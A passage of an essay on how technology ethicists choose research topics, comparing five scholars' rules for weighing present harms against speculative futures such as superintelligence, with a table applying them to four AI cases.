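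Research on existential risk also has gaps. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that many treated AI as a kind of person, with awareness or wishes. Few discussed the infrastructure AI needs, the power of the companies that own it, or what people might do in response. This is good evidence for the charge of determinism against journal articles, but the study left out books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place.

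Ethicists can neglect suffering even when they aren't thinking about the future. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read 526 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at the two leading AI ethics conferences. They noted whether each paper dealt with a concrete use or people's experience, and whether it named the groups at risk. They judged the papers' attention to harm done to marginalized people mostly well-intentioned but "shallow".

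Part of the reason may be a focus on mathematics. *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption* (2023) cites a four-year analysis of one of these conferences, which found that quantitative work on fairness was displacing discussion of policy and governance. Working on a formula for fairness can distract researchers from people such as rejected job applicants as much as thinking about superintelligence can.

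Ethicists who turn to an existing technology can evidently still speculate about it. Many took up deep-brain stimulation, Nordmann's favourite neglected topic, and a large number of them warned that the electrodes could change a patient's personality or identity. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports a later count by Gilbert and colleagues, in which only 21 of 64 empirical papers had found personality changes and only 8 of those 21 offered significant evidence.

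Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that the trials Gilbert's team wanted might not be able to show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. So the ethicists may have been right, but they wrote with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

All these studies describe what researchers published, and none measures whether the charges of hype and determinism changed anyone's choice of topic. Claims about that influence therefore rest on argument. Researchers could investigate it by asking ethicists which projects they dropped and why, or by comparing the applications that funders accepted with those they rejected. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026), which compares work on robot rights with work on algorithmic bias, recommends regularly tracking publications, funding and citations in policy documents.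 Such tracking would show which topics get support but would miss any that people were afraid to propose.

### Five rules for choosing a future

Vinsel advises researchers to start from pain people are suffering now. They would first read the established work on problems such as unsafe housing, dirty water, insecure jobs and stress, and then look for the technologies that contribute to them.

Selwyn gives Julia Ticona's research as an example. She wanted to know how people in precarious jobs use digital technology, so she looked for them in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores instead of starting with a fashionable app. The workers she studied had access to technology, and their phones tied them into a job market that profited from treating them badly. Researchers often assume instead that poor people suffer from a lack of access.

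This rule would have worked well for AI companions, whose effects surprised most observers. Someone who had spent years talking to lonely teenagers might have noticed these effects much sooner.

However, ethicists who study only present harms leave out technologies that don't exist yet, and Collingridge's dilemma implies that by the time those technologies cause harm, they are often hard to change. Researchers can also misjudge which technologies are already causing harm. Selwyn's summary includes face recognition among the emerging technologies that critics study without asking how common they are, yet face recognition had already led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams.

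Nordmann wants ethicists to ask why anyone should accept a given promise today, which limits them to futures that somebody is promoting. Lazar would let them study anything within the technological horizon.

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, answered Nordmann in 2010 and developed his answer in a later book. Grunwald thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technology, on two conditions. The ethicist must make clear what kind of knowledge about the future she is relying on. She must also accept that her work on the speculative parts is what he calls explorative philosophy, not applied ethics. This work includes interpreting what people's visions mean, asking what they imply about human beings, and examining how anyone could know such things.

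Under this rule, a philosopher studying mind-reading machines could separate what brain scientists have shown from what promoters hope for, and explore why people want their thoughts to be private, but presumably couldn't offer the result to a parliament as a reason to pass a law. This restraint would have spared nanoethicists some embarrassment. It suits AI less well, because companies and governments already spend large sums on speculative visions, and whether they should is a question of applied ethics.

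De Jong matches the method to the technology's maturity. She calls the early study of visions and concepts "meaning-oriented" ethics, and the later study of consequences "outcomes-oriented" ethics. She suspects that ethicists often reverse this order. She has the impression, though she has not counted the papers, that writers on quantum technology favour computers and neglect sensors, which are much closer to use.

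Her exception for severe dangers applies only if the expectations are realistic and well supported. She thinks it may cover organizations already replacing encryption that a large quantum computer could break. People who fear superintelligence will say it covers them too, and her scale can't show whether they are right.

### The same four questions under each rule

The table applies the five rules to biased hiring software, AI agents on platforms, the end of most paid work, and democratic control of superintelligence. The rules' inventors have not worked through all four cases, so most entries are inferences from their general advice.

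| Rule | Hiring software | Agents on platforms | End of most paid work | Control of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinsel: start from present suffering | Begin with rejected applicants | Begin with shoppers and sellers whom platforms already exploit | Study people who are losing work or can't find any | Study people who have no say over the systems that judge them now |
| Nordmann: question the promise | Ask why employers should believe it finds good workers | Ask why users should believe the agent will serve them | Ask why anyone should accept the promised abundance | Ask why the public should accept the companies' aim |
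| Grunwald: explore, and clarify what is known | Use ordinary applied ethics | Use applied ethics for today's agents, exploration for later ones | Explore what work means to people, without advising on policy | Explore what self-government means, without advising on policy |
| De Jong: match the method to maturity | Measure consequences | Study consequences of agents on sale | Examine visions and the concept of work | Examine visions, and outcomes only if the danger is severe and well supported |
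| Lazar: stay within the horizon | Study likely next versions | Identify hazards and opportunities in today's economy | Trace the change step by step from present employers and laws | Test the companies' plans, then the theories of democracy that might fail |

All five rules support work on biased hiring software and some work on platform agents. Four of them also have similar implications for work on superintelligence, because Nordmann, Grunwald, de Jong and Lazar would all let an ethicist begin with what the companies say they want to build. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because de Jong drew on Nordmann's and Grunwald's methods when she described meaning-oriented ethics.

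Vinsel's rule leads ethicists away from studying superintelligence, but possibly toward research useful for controlling it. A public that can't find out why a computer stopped somebody's benefits, or get the decision reversed, is unlikely to control a far more capable machine. Research on how people successfully challenge such decisions today would help whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

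The rules differ most over the end of paid work. De Jong's scale of maturity covers the systems that might end paid work, but not the end of paid work itself, because that is a social outcome and not a technology. Lazar's method would allow an ethicist to recommend, for instance, that governments separate medical insurance from employment before the jobs disappear. Grunwald's method would not allow this if her reason was speculative. She could avoid the dispute by pointing out that the change would also help people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession. That argument would not work for a recommendation that makes sense only in a world without work, such as closing the schools that train people for jobs.

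None of these rules requires an ethicist to check how many people already work on a question, though that affects what she gives up by choosing it over another. If everyone followed Vinsel, nobody would study superintelligence, and under Lazar's rule families would still face accusations based on the old fraud software. *Whose Safety?* counts 1,282 papers on AI safety in 2025 and 69 on race. A small number doesn't prove that a subject deserves more work, but it is a reason to consider that subject before a more popular one.
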